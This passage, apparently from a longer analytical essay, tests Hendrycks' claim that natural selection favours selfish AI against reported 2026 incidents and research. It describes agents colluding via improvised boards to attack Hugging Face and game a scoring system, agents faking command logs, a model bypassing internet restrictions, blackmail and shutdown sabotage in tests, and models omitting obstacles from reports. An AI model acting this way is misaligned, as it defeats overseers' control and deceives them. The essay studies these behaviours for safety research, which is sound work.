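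Such an experiment would still take place in a breeder scenario. To study an ecosystem scenario, researchers would have to let agents start their own copies and pay for their own computing power. They could do this fairly safely in a closed simulation with imitation money and no internet connection. They would still choose the simulation's rules, just as Lenski chose the sugar that his bacteria lived on, but not which agents reproduced.

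## Traits that pass between running agents and through training data

In May 2026, some of OpenAI's agents began leaving notes for one another, without being asked, on an internal server meant for software packages. In July, about 1,200 agents used a similar message board during a test of hacking ability, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. If habits and tricks can spread between agents in this way, traits might evolve without any developer choosing them.

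We know about the incident mainly from two reports published in August, a technical report by OpenAI and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). For the METR report, staff from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, examined about 1,300 transcripts. They relied heavily on AI agents and warn that those agents made mistakes.

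### What the agents copied

The agents copied text, sending more than 70,000 messages and files that contained requests, findings, programs and conventions for using the board. They had no need to copy weights, because about 95% of those in the attack already ran the same internal research model (the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol).

Some of these conventions had competing versions. On 9 July, an agent set up a personal mailbox and announced it, but no other agent posted there. About five hours later, a second agent seems to have invented the idea independently, and agents did use its inbox. The earliest clear case of copying that METR found came about eight hours after that, when an agent looked at another inbox and used the same naming pattern to create its own, which eventually held 124 entries. There were also two message boards, and the one that started five hours after the other became much more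 popular.

So variants existed, and some left more copies than others. But each contest happened only once, and luck could easily have decided it. The second inbox also belonged to an agent whose teammates were working on the same task and had reason to write to it. To show that a convention spread because of its design, a researcher would need to observe many competing conventions and count how many agents saw each one and how many then used it.

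Text can also outlast the agent that wrote it. One agent passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a larger budget. A later wave of agents adopted the first wave's method of signing messages. On 19 July, agents running a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left on the server, and used them to regain administrator access. This kind of inheritance doesn't require related weights, since any model that can read the text can use it.

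*Interactive Alignment* (2026) concludes that the reports make "a strong case for memetic evolutionary dynamics", meaning evolution among ideas that pass from one agent to another. The reports show agents passing on ideas, but contain much less evidence that some ideas spread further because of their traits.

### A shared goal and shared training

The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and many of these were probably impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. Agents that could not solve their tasks had the same reason to look for ways to fool the scoring system, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

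On 11 July, after one agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, participation among agents on the board rose from about 20% to over 90%. The agents that joined were already running and changed what they were doing after reading the board; they did not replace agents that had refused. This change in behavior was learning, even though it spread from agent to agent.

The attack displaced other projects, so one could treat the plan, rather than the agent, as the unit of selection. Its spread would still resemble demand more than blind selection. According to METR, agents joined the attack because they thought it would help their shared research and because they were inclined to help their peers.

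OpenAI traces the habit of using message boards to training. Its models learn to work together through an official collaboration tool, and in rare cases they used improvised channels when the tool was switched off. Training then reinforced the use of these channels. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but the rate of more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

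An accidental experiment supports this account. On 6 July, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the package server, which deleted all the messages on the old one. Two days later, agents were leaving messages again, by a different method. They could not have read the deleted messages, but the main model had been trained while the earlier board existed, so the habit probably persisted in the weights.

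Some of the agents' behaviour is also hard to explain by selection for individual success. Agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for others, sometimes under pressure from agents acting as recruiters. If failing agents left fewer successors, selection would normally act against this behaviour. It could still favour helping among agents that shared weights, much as it can favour animals that help their relatives, but neither report tracks successors.

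On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. Like the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, this was artificial selection, because people chose which models to drop.

### Fashions on a German wiki

OpenAI's agents had also shared answers to timed questions on several small German wikis. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) analysed 1,201 usernames that wrote on pages about these questions, mostly between 16 and 22 June. A typical agent was active for about two hours and remembered nothing afterwards.

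The agents chose their own usernames, building them from pieces such as "Scout" and "Helper". If 20% of the last thirty names contained "Scout", about 20% of newcomers used it too. De Marzo and colleagues compared the names with a neutral model, in which each newcomer picks three pieces. For each piece, the newcomer has a 93% chance of copying one at random from the last thirty names, and otherwise invents one. The model predicted 252 different pieces, and the agents used 256. It predicted that 477 agents would use the most popular piece, and 432 did.

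The research on baby names showed that a popularity distribution can look neutral when it isn't. The direct measurements of copying are better evidence. They suggest that some pieces became common because agents had recently used them, not because they were better.

De Marzo and colleagues also studied 17 choices of wording, such as "CONFIRMED" or "confirmed". Agents mostly copied the form that was common on the page, but also had habits of their own. In the fitted model, the probability of writing form A is

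$$P(A) = \mu_A + (1-\mu_A-\mu_B)\,\rho$$

where $\rho$ is the share of A already on the page, $\mu_A$ is the probability of writing A after seeing only B, and $\mu_B$ is the reverse.

These habits are a form of mutation bias. Agents that saw only "confirmed" still wrote "CONFIRMED" 14% of the time. Suppose agents that saw only "CONFIRMED" wrote "confirmed" 6% of the time (an invented figure), and each round of agents saw only what the previous round wrote. The share of "CONFIRMED" would then rise from 10% to 50% in five rounds and settle at 70%, although no agent preferred to copy it.

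This doesn't rule out selection for more useful traits, since none of the three models accounts for whether an answer was correct or a workaround succeeded. Usernames would make a good comparison because they didn't affect an agent's test. If a workaround spread much faster than equally visible pieces of usernames, copying whatever was in view wouldn't explain the difference. Agents might then be choosing workarounds because they worked, which is closer to demand.

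### Forums and skill marketplaces

Moltbook is a forum where AI agents write the posts. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied about 179,000 agents there over 100 days and looked closely at 42 communities. Posts became significantly more alike in 12 of these communities and less alike in eight, while the vocabularies of different communities became more different from each other.

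Newcomers already resembled the community they joined, and agents whose posts were close to its average stayed active longer. Agents that stayed for a long time did not become more like their neighbours. This looks more like selection than learning, because the make-up of the communities changed while individual agents stayed much the same.

There are other explanations, though. Someone who sets up an agent to discuss finance will probably send it to a finance forum, which would explain why newcomers fit in. The owner also decides how long to keep the agent running. Prolific agents may look more typical than they are because they partly set the average that Li and colleagues compared them with. Posts closer to the average also got more votes, but scores were only about 3% higher for an increase of 0.1 in similarity (on a scale with a maximum of 1).

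Even if conformity kept agents active, this would be selection within a generation. It would affect later generations only if people setting up new agents copied the ones that had lasted. So far there is little sign of steady change across the whole forum. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that the forum's vocabulary kept turning over without converging, a pattern that random copying could also produce.

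Agent skills are a better place to look for selection. A skill is a file of instructions, often with some code, that tells an agent how to do a task. According to *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (2026), one marketplace lists over 2 million skills, and people reuse them largely by copying and editing the files. Skills therefore vary and pass on their traits, and anyone can count the copies, but the marketplaces don't record which skill each copy came from.

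Popularity is very uneven on both kinds of platform. On Moltbook, the top 10% of agents receive nearly half of all incoming interactions, according to *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026). In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) found that the top 10% of skills in the registry for OpenClaw, an agent program, received 46.93% of downloads. As with model downloads, random copying alone could produce this inequality.

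A researcher could test whether selection favours skills that give agents more access than they need. As in the test of reduced refusal, she could compare siblings, in this case edited versions of one skill that request different levels of access, and count the further copies each version leaves. She would also need to ask people why they chose a version. They might choose one with wider access because it works more often, or without noticing the difference.

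Existing data are inadequate for this test. Automated security scanners measure the trait poorly, since the three that Xiong and Zhang compared disagreed about 38% of the skills they all covered. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) examined 6,309 listings but excluded the most popular skills and the unused ones. That makes sense in a security study, but this test needs both groups because they are the biggest successes and the failures.

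### Preferences passed on through numbers

Traits can also spread when developers train one model on another's output. Cloud and colleagues (2025) showed that this can happen even if the output seems to have nothing to do with the trait, and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open-weight models as follows:

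1. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal, such as cats, and had it continue sequences of random numbers.
2. They discarded any answer that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers, and kept 10,000.
3. They trained a "student" model on these numbers, without the instruction about the animal.
4. They asked the student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each.

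The student often named the teacher's animal. In one set of tests with a Qwen model, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%.

Cloud and colleagues found that the trait passes only if the teacher and student share a base model. A plausible reason is that the teacher's preference slightly changes which numbers it generates. If the student starts from the same weights, learning to generate those numbers also pushes it towards the preference. In an unrelated model, the same numbers may have no connection to the preference. Subliminal learning would therefore pass traits mainly within a family of models, whereas any model can read a message.

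Nief and colleagues found that the effect was fragile. It appeared when they used LoRA, which trains a small add-on instead of all the model's weights, but only if the add-on was neither too small nor too large. It disappeared when they trained all the weights, and they didn't find it in Llama 3.1. It also depended heavily on the system prompt. With a ChatGPT system prompt in both training and testing, one student model mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers, but with Qwen's usual prompt in testing, the figure fell to 0.9%.

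This makes subliminal learning look unreliable as a way for traits to spread in practice, but it may not settle the question for closed models. Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect in OpenAI models they trained through the company's service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models.

### From inheritance to selection

Subliminal learning shows that a student model can inherit a trait that nobody meant to pass on. It doesn't show selection, because the experimenters decided which teachers to use and how many students each one had, so a teacher's preference for wolves did not get it more students. In terms of the Price equation, the experiments measure how well the trait survives transmission, but not its covariance with fitness.

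Selection would require the trait to affect which models' output becomes training data. For example, a company might train its next model on the conversations users rated highest. If flattering models get higher ratings, they will supply more of the data. In that case, the flattery would be visible in the text, and the company could filter it out.

Subliminal learning would matter more for correlated responses. Suppose a company chooses a teacher model because it is good at maths, and trains a student model only on the teacher's correct solutions. If the teacher also has an unrelated bad habit, the student might pick it up from those solutions, even though they look ordinary.

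Inheritance must also be strong enough for selection to have a lasting effect. Suppose the two assistants in the Price equation example are teachers, one flattering in 60% of its answers and the other in 20%, and the first has three times as many students. Selection again adds 10 points to the average of 40%. But if the first teacher's students inherit only half of its extra 40 points, they flatter in 40% of their answers, while the second teacher's students flatter in 20%. Weak inheritance then takes away 15 points, and the new average is 35%. To keep the average from falling, the first teacher's students would have to inherit at least two-thirds of the extra 40 points.

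An experiment could supply the missing part:

- Start with twenty teachers from the same base model that differ in a harmless preference, and train the preference into their weights so that it doesn't depend on a prompt.
- In one set of runs, give more students to the teachers that score best on some task. In another, assign the same numbers of students at random.
- Use the students as the next teachers, and continue for at least five generations.
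- Repeat the experiment with students from a different base model, which should block most subliminal inheritance.

If the preference became more common only when task scores determined the number of students, selection would be responsible. Starting several populations with different pairings of preference and ability would show whether the preference itself raised scores or spread only because it was paired with ability (a correlated response).

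A habit could also spread by both routes. Transcripts of agents working together might become training data for a later model, which would then have the habit without reading any message board. METR did not investigate whether the research model had generated training data for other models. OpenAI plans to identify and filter synthetic data that could introduce or reinforce misaligned behaviour, and to test the models it uses as teachers. Testing the teachers is important because a filter for suspicious content would miss a preference hidden in numbers.

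### What developers and platforms would need to log

The 2026 studies had unusually rich data, but each lacked something that a test for selection needs.

| Record | What it would show | Gap in the 2026 data |
|---|---|---|
| Every agent launched, with its model, prompt and task | Which agents could have adopted a trait but didn't | METR's main set of transcripts covers only agents that interacted with the board |
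| What each agent read and wrote, with exact times | Whether an agent copied a trait or invented it | METR had to reconstruct the times of actions, and the wiki's records show what agents could see but not what they read |
| Why each agent stopped running | Whether a trait affected survival | METR could not explain why many agents stopped at once on 12 July |
| The source of each copied skill or prompt | Which variants left descendants | Skill marketplaces don't track copies |
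| Daily rankings, download counts and removals | Whether a skill's position on the site caused its success | Researchers often have only snapshots |

Agents must not be able to alter these logs, so the logs should come from a separate system that the agents can't reach. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts contained faked records, in which an agent appeared to run one command but actually ran another. The examples it found were small tests, but it could not rule out subtler fakes.

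To trace traits through training data, developers would need to label every batch of model output with the exact model that produced it, that model's base model, the prompt and any filters. They would also need to record which later models trained on each batch. They should keep rejected batches and the scores used to choose among all the batches, because otherwise nobody could tell whether a trait affected the choice. Archived copies of the models that produced the data would let researchers measure traits that nobody thought to test at the time.

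Reward records from training are just as important for testing the learning explanation. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine whether particular training runs caused misbehaviour by reinforcing it. Companies wouldn't have to publish all of this. In the Hugging Face investigation, outside researchers worked with unredacted transcripts at OpenAI's offices, and the company removed confidential details from their report before publication.

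## How the predictions of 2023 have fared

Hendrycks published his paper in March 2023, and enough time has passed to check some of his predictions. Five of his claims are specific enough to test.

- Competition will lead companies to stop checking their AI systems. After months or years without any need for correction, "oversight will be removed in the name of efficiency".
- Agents with weaker constraints "will generally outperform" stricter ones.
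- Some traits will recur in separate systems, including seeming useful, deceiving people and avoiding deactivation.
- Companies with less capable designs "will copy more capable designs".
- Developers who build considerate systems will lose out to developers who don't.

Each claim needs separate scores for whether the outcome occurred, whether differential copying caused it, and whether a rival explanation would have predicted it just as well.

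Hendrycks uses too loose a standard for the question about copying. In an appendix, he says that selecting an AI to make it more competitive is "easily interpreted as natural selection", and that nearly all industrial AI development would then qualify. The scores here require evidence that people or programs copied or kept some systems more often because of the trait.

He also deserves some leniency because several of the claims come from a story he calls speculative and "far from certain", and the paper is mainly about the coming decades.

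### Oversight

AI companies have delegated more work to AI. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, based on ratings by its own models. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the company said that Claude had written over 80% of the code it merged in May.

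But a company can delegate work and still check it. Anthropic says that people supervise the work Claude leads. At OpenAI, over half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours still needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its framework for managing catastrophic risks, includes a plan to log all critical AI development activities and use AI to search the logs for problems. This would increase monitoring, but people would do a smaller share of it.

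Hendrycks expected companies to drop their checks after a long period without trouble, but 2026 was not such a period. That summer, OpenAI tightened its controls and paused internal work on GPT-6 Astra that did not meet them, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (August 2026). The outcome he expected has occurred only in part, and the conditions for fully testing his prediction have not yet arisen.

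There is no evidence that differential copying caused the delegation. A manager who drops a weekly review because it takes too long is making a design decision, and would probably make it even without a competitor. For selection to be the cause, teams that kept their reviews would have to shrink, or other teams would have to imitate them less. To find out, we would need to know how much of the agents' work each team reads, and companies don't publish that.

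### Weaker constraints

Nobody seems to have tested whether loosely constrained agents do better in ordinary commercial use. In Ying and colleagues' bidding experiment, agents guided to deceive won more new contracts than agents guided to be honest, but the difference could easily have been chance. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra was more persistent than its predecessor and worse at staying within its authorised tasks, but OpenAI shelved it before customers could choose whether to use it.

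Whether breaking rules pays depends on how often someone notices. Suppose an agent gains $g$ for its owner each time it breaks a rule unnoticed, costs the owner $L$ each time someone catches it, and gets caught with probability $d$. The looser agent does better if

$$(1-d)\,g > d\,L, \quad \text{or} \quad d < \frac{g}{g+L}$$

If the gain is $10,000 and the loss is $1 million, the looser agent does better only if fewer than about 1% of its violations are detected. If the loss is also $10,000, that threshold rises to 50%.

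Hendrycks allows for this, since one of his looser agents risks getting caught only when "the fines do not exceed the profits". That makes his argument more sensible but his prediction harder to score. If strict agents did better in some industry, he could say that the fines there exceeded the profits. He also doesn't define "outperform", and an agent might finish more tasks but still lose its owner money.

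### Traits that recur

The prediction about recurring traits has done better. Flattery is common across the leading models, and so is deception in tests. For *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues gave 16 models from several developers access to a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The researchers had seen no evidence of such behaviour in real use.

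Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish tested shutdown more directly in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025). Models worked through simple maths problems on a computer that was due to shut down before they finished. Several sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, even when their instructions told them not to interfere. The sabotage rate reached 97% under some conditions, but it varied a lot with the wording and position of the instructions.

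Hendrycks compares such traits to eyes and teeth, which evolved independently in different branches of life. Independent origins are good evidence of selection in animals, because a squid could not have copied its eyes from a mammal. But AI developers train on much of the same text, use similar methods and read one another's papers. If five companies' models all resist shutdown, the trait may have a single shared origin.

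There is also no evidence that developers had been discarding models that were easy to shut down and building on those that resisted. Learning would explain the result at least as well as selection, since staying switched on helps a model finish its maths problems.

Hendrycks describes a proper selection mechanism for deception. In a large population of AI systems, a few might be able to hide their faults. People would be less likely to switch those systems off, so the ability would become more common. Researchers could check this by testing archived models for deception and comparing the results with how long each stayed in service. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it was more deceptive, is a single case against this mechanism, though the company's tests had detected the deception.

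He remarked in passing that charming AI systems would create emotional dependency and that proposals to destroy them would cause outrage. That is a fair description of the protests when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, although demand explains them at least as well as selection does.

### Copying between rivals

Companies copy successful designs. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. By the following spring, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic had released reasoning models too.

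If the unit of selection is a design practice, this is differential copying, because other developers adopted the practice after it succeeded. But they also knew what they were copying and why, so design explains it too. Companies imitate successful products in every industry, so someone who had never heard of natural selection would have given this prediction a probability near 100%. Its success is therefore almost no evidence for the theory behind it.

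Developers also copy some traits by accident. Hendrycks points out that early programs such as the chess computer Deep Blue followed explicit rules that people could inspect, and that deep learning replaced them because it performed better. Deep learning was also much harder to understand, but nobody adopted it for that reason, so the loss of transparency looks like a correlated response to selection for performance. This may be the best historical example in his paper.

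He expected AI to become even more opaque. Reasoning models are a partial exception, because they write out intermediate steps that people can read. Experiments by Baker and colleagues showed that these steps can leave out misbehaviour, but the steps still give a monitor more evidence than the answer alone. Developers copied the method largely because it improved performance, so competition for performance doesn't always make AI harder to inspect.

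Safety practices also spread by imitation. Anthropic published the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic's later change to that policy is probably the best evidence for Hendrycks's view of competition. In early versions, Anthropic said it would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safety measures kept the risks acceptable, which implied that it would pause if necessary. It dropped the pledge on 24 February 2026. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

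Anthropic describes this as a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic now lists some measures only as recommendations for the whole industry. Williams and Freund say these include security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model's weights.

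The change was smaller than it sounds. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic did not weaken any protection already in place, and that the old policy had an escape clause. From the second version on, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever pause. The new version added regular public risk reports and a list of nonbinding safety goals. Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May.

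Competition did weaken a safety commitment at Anthropic, as Hendrycks expected, but the change came about by design rather than selection. Under selection, careful companies would first lose ground, and careless ones would take their place. Anthropic writes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", and it changed its policy because it foresaw a loss.

Hendrycks would answer that people who act under competitive pressure are acting on behalf of natural selection, even when they appear to be in control. That may be a good description of how Anthropic's managers felt. Whether a company gives up a precaution before or after losing customers may also matter little to someone worried about safety. But the order matters for predicting what happens next, because natural selection involves no foresight, while people who can foresee a loss can also foresee the benefits of an agreement.

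The new policy makes a further test possible. Anthropic commits to delaying development as needed in two situations:

- It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then need a strong argument that it had contained catastrophic risk.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument. It would then have to match their efforts to reduce risk.

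If competition limits Anthropic's caution, Anthropic should be more cautious when it has a clear lead. Competition would be a poor excuse for carrying on without a strong safety argument if it had such a lead. Unfortunately, Anthropic itself decides whether it has one.

A kind of selection could still follow among the frameworks themselves. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If several drop their pause pledges because Anthropic did, the version without a pledge will have spread by copying. With only a dozen companies, though, it would be hard to tell copying from companies reaching the same conclusion separately.

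### The pauses of 2026

A few months after Anthropic gave up its pledge, Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their work. On 18 August, OpenAI said it had stopped training aimed at deployment for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

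OpenAI paused again in September after an agent got past restrictions on its internet access during a training run and consulted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI then stopped all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models.

These pauses count against a simple version of the forecast, in which competition leaves no room for caution. They are weaker evidence against the claim that caution loses in the long run. At three releases a year, two weeks is about 12% of the time between releases, a delay that a company can probably make up. OpenAI was releasing new models again by November. Both companies were also responding to incidents that had already happened, and such pauses are easier to justify than precautionary ones.

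Leading developers also began to argue for slowing down. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed about pacing and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). But Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

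It is easy to support a slowdown before anyone has to slow down, and the evaluators were the only part that Anthropic committed to on its own. Even a successful agreement would not show that Hendrycks's reasoning was wrong, because his forecast made an exception for unprecedented cooperation, and he urged companies and states to attempt it.

### Whether careful developers lose

So far, advertising safety has not put Anthropic out of business. Its annualised revenue passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026, according to a source quoted in Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*. OpenAI's was over $40 billion in mid-August, according to The Business Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*. Even if the two companies count revenue differently, Anthropic is clearly not far behind OpenAI.

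This doesn't show that customers reward safety. They may choose Claude because it writes good code. Anyone who thinks Anthropic stopped being careful when it dropped its pledge could also argue that it succeeded by becoming less careful. A fair test would have to define "careful" independently of which companies succeeded.

It is also early to judge the prediction. If it meant a 90% chance that careful developers would lose within ten years, with the same risk each year, there would still be about a 45% chance of no such loss in the first three and a half years. If it meant 90% within thirty years, that chance would be about 76%. Anthropic's success should therefore make us somewhat less confident in the ten-year version but should hardly change our confidence in the thirty-year one, and Hendrycks did not say which he meant.

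### The scores

| Claim | Did it happen? | Did differential copying cause it? | Would a rival explanation predict it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies remove oversight | Partly | No sign of it | Yes, design |
| Weaker constraints win | Unknown | Unknown | Possibly, learning |
| Bad traits recur | Yes in tests, less clearly in use | Not shown | Yes, learning |
| Rivals copy successful designs | Yes | Yes, among design practices | Yes, design and demand |
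| Careful developers lose | Not so far | Nothing to explain yet | Demand predicts the opposite if buyers value safety |

Hendrycks predicted outcomes fairly well. When chatbots were still new to most people, he foresaw flattering models, deception, heavy delegation and pressure on safety commitments. The evidence for his explanation, natural selection, is much weaker. Differential copying is clearly at work in only one of his predictions, and nearly everybody would have made that prediction.

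A correct forecast only weakly supports selection if learning made the same outcome almost as likely. Even alarming results from the shutdown tests could therefore leave someone almost as unsure about their cause as before.

Other claims in the paper are too vague to score. Its main conclusion is that "the most influential AI agents will be selfish", but it gives no date and no measure of influence. Hendrycks also says that selfishness need not involve self-preservation or power-seeking, so he could still be right if AI agents showed neither. He forecasts millions of AI generations, but only in a later stage of development, and he doesn't say when that stage will begin.

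In "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans" (2023), Dan Hendrycks comes closest to a measurable claim when he lists the conditions that would make selection intense: fast adaptation, many varied AI systems, and strong economic or international competition. All three seem to have increased since 2023. But he doesn't say how much of each is needed, and even in a highly competitive industry, AI systems' traits can still change mostly because developers design them differently.

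### The domestication forecast

Boudry and Friederich made a rival forecast in a paper that circulated in 2024 and was published in 2025. They expected developers to try to weed out AI systems that showed signs of selfishness, desire for dominance or deceit, which would put such systems at a reproductive disadvantage. They quote the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who wrote that a system that "didn't do what we want would be severely unfit and soon die out".

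The part about developers' efforts has come true. OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update within days, stopped using the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. People still decide which models to release. Nobody has reported a model producing and releasing its own successor, though Claude may lead a quarter of Anthropic's research work.

The efforts have been less successful at removing the traits. GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles from its reports, even though OpenAI had shelved the model that came between them. In simulations by the UK AI Security Institute, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra carried out an unrequested attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*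 (September 2026). OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, so customers would not have used quite the same system. But domestication should make the model itself tamer, which is different from strengthening the safeguards around it.

The forecast does better than Hendrycks's on the question of cause, because we know that people removed particular models for particular faults. Still, much of the obedience of current models comes from training, which is learning rather than selection. A company that trained every model to follow instructions and never discarded one would probably get fairly obedient models too. Hendrycks also expected people to select against bad behaviour, so the fact that they tried doesn't by itself favour either forecast.

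Whether unauthorised actions count against domestication depends on how domestication is defined. Boudry and Friederich define it by who controls reproduction, so a dog that bites people is still domesticated if its owner decides whether it breeds. By that definition, the Hugging Face attack does not refute them, because OpenAI chose which models to run and later stopped running them.

Another case comes closer to self-replication. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, some dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* reports that a malicious software package from one model, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. The package spread without authorisation, but it was not a copy of the model, so Mythos 5 left no descendants on those systems.

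These actions do count against the more reassuring claim that selection by people tends to produce docile AI. People still control reproduction, yet some models act against their instructions. Either the selection for docility is too weak, or something else, such as training for persistence, counteracts it.

Boudry and Friederich can also defend their domestication forecast against apparent counterexamples in two ways. First, they say that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", since an army could breed lethal AI systems under full human control. This is reasonable, but it means that a harmful AI need not count against their forecast. Second, they count deception as Darwinian only if it builds up over many generations without an effective response from designers at any stage. This condition is so strict that a single successful round of retraining could disqualify an otherwise clear case of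 selection.

Boudry and Friederich's examples from other industries are stronger. Flying became safer while airlines competed, because passengers cared about safety and crashes damaged an airline's reputation. Security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. They acknowledge that AI has more varied uses than aircraft and is harder to understand, which makes it harder to regulate.

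An unsafe airline endangers its own customers, whereas OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and most ChatGPT users lost nothing. Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (September 2026) cites unnamed sources for a figure far above August's. If that figure is even roughly right, customers did not punish OpenAI for the attack. Competition for customers is therefore unlikely to make AI safer for third parties unless courts or regulators make developers pay for the damage their systems cause.

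### Predictions that could fail

Neither side has offered predictions with dates. The table gives four that follow reasonably well from their arguments, though neither side has endorsed them. The first three restate Hendrycks's claims, and the last restates the domestication forecast.

| Prediction | Deadline | Measure | It fails if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition erodes pause pledges | End of 2027 | Companies other than Anthropic that had a pledge on 24 February 2026 and have since dropped or weakened it | Fewer than a quarter have done so |
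| Agents that don't ask permission keep more customers | End of 2027 | Customers still using each of two versions after six months, with versions assigned at random | The version that asks keeps as many or more |
| Pre-release selection favours hidden dishonesty | End of 2028 | Misreporting on a test that nobody used to choose between candidates | The chosen model misreports more than the median rejected one in 10 or fewer of 20 batches |
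| Selection by people makes AI more docile | End of 2028 | Unauthorised actions per 1,000 tasks, on the same secret test, for each flagship model of three large developers from January 2027 | The rate is no lower at the end for two of the three |

The prediction about pledges would count as a success if companies dropped at least half of them, and would be undecided if they dropped between a quarter and a half. Success would support the claim about competition. To support the claim about selection, a researcher would also have to show that companies copied the weaker version from one another, perhaps using their stated reasons or shared wording as evidence.

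The permission test needs two versions of one assistant, identical except that one asks permission before going beyond its task. The tasks should all be harmless, such as reorganising files that have a backup. With 2,000 customers in each group and about 60% of them staying, a gap of 5 percentage points would be more than three standard errors, and so unlikely to be due to chance. A gap of less than 2 points in favour of the version that doesn't ask should also count as a failure, because a trait with such a small advantage would take a very long time to spread. The testers should then tell customers about the difference and let them choose again. If customers still prefer the assistant that doesn't ask, demand explains its success.

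Only the companies have the candidate models needed to test for hidden dishonesty, so outside evaluators would have to run the test on their premises. If the choice of model had nothing to do with honesty, the chosen model would misreport more than the median rejected one in about half the batches. A result of 15 or more out of 20 batches would occur by chance only about 2% of the time, and would be the first direct evidence of the mechanism that Hendrycks described. A result between 11 and 14 would be inconclusive. The evaluators should also compare candidates of similar ability, in case companies simply choose the most capable model and it also misreports more.

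The domestication forecast should also fail, whatever the docility tests show, if independent investigators document a feral AI system before the end of 2028. Feral here means that the system kept copies of itself running for 30 days, through at least three rounds of copying, on machines whose owners had not agreed. The investigators should also record whether the later copies differed from the first in ways that helped them last, because without such differences the system would not yet have begun to evolve.
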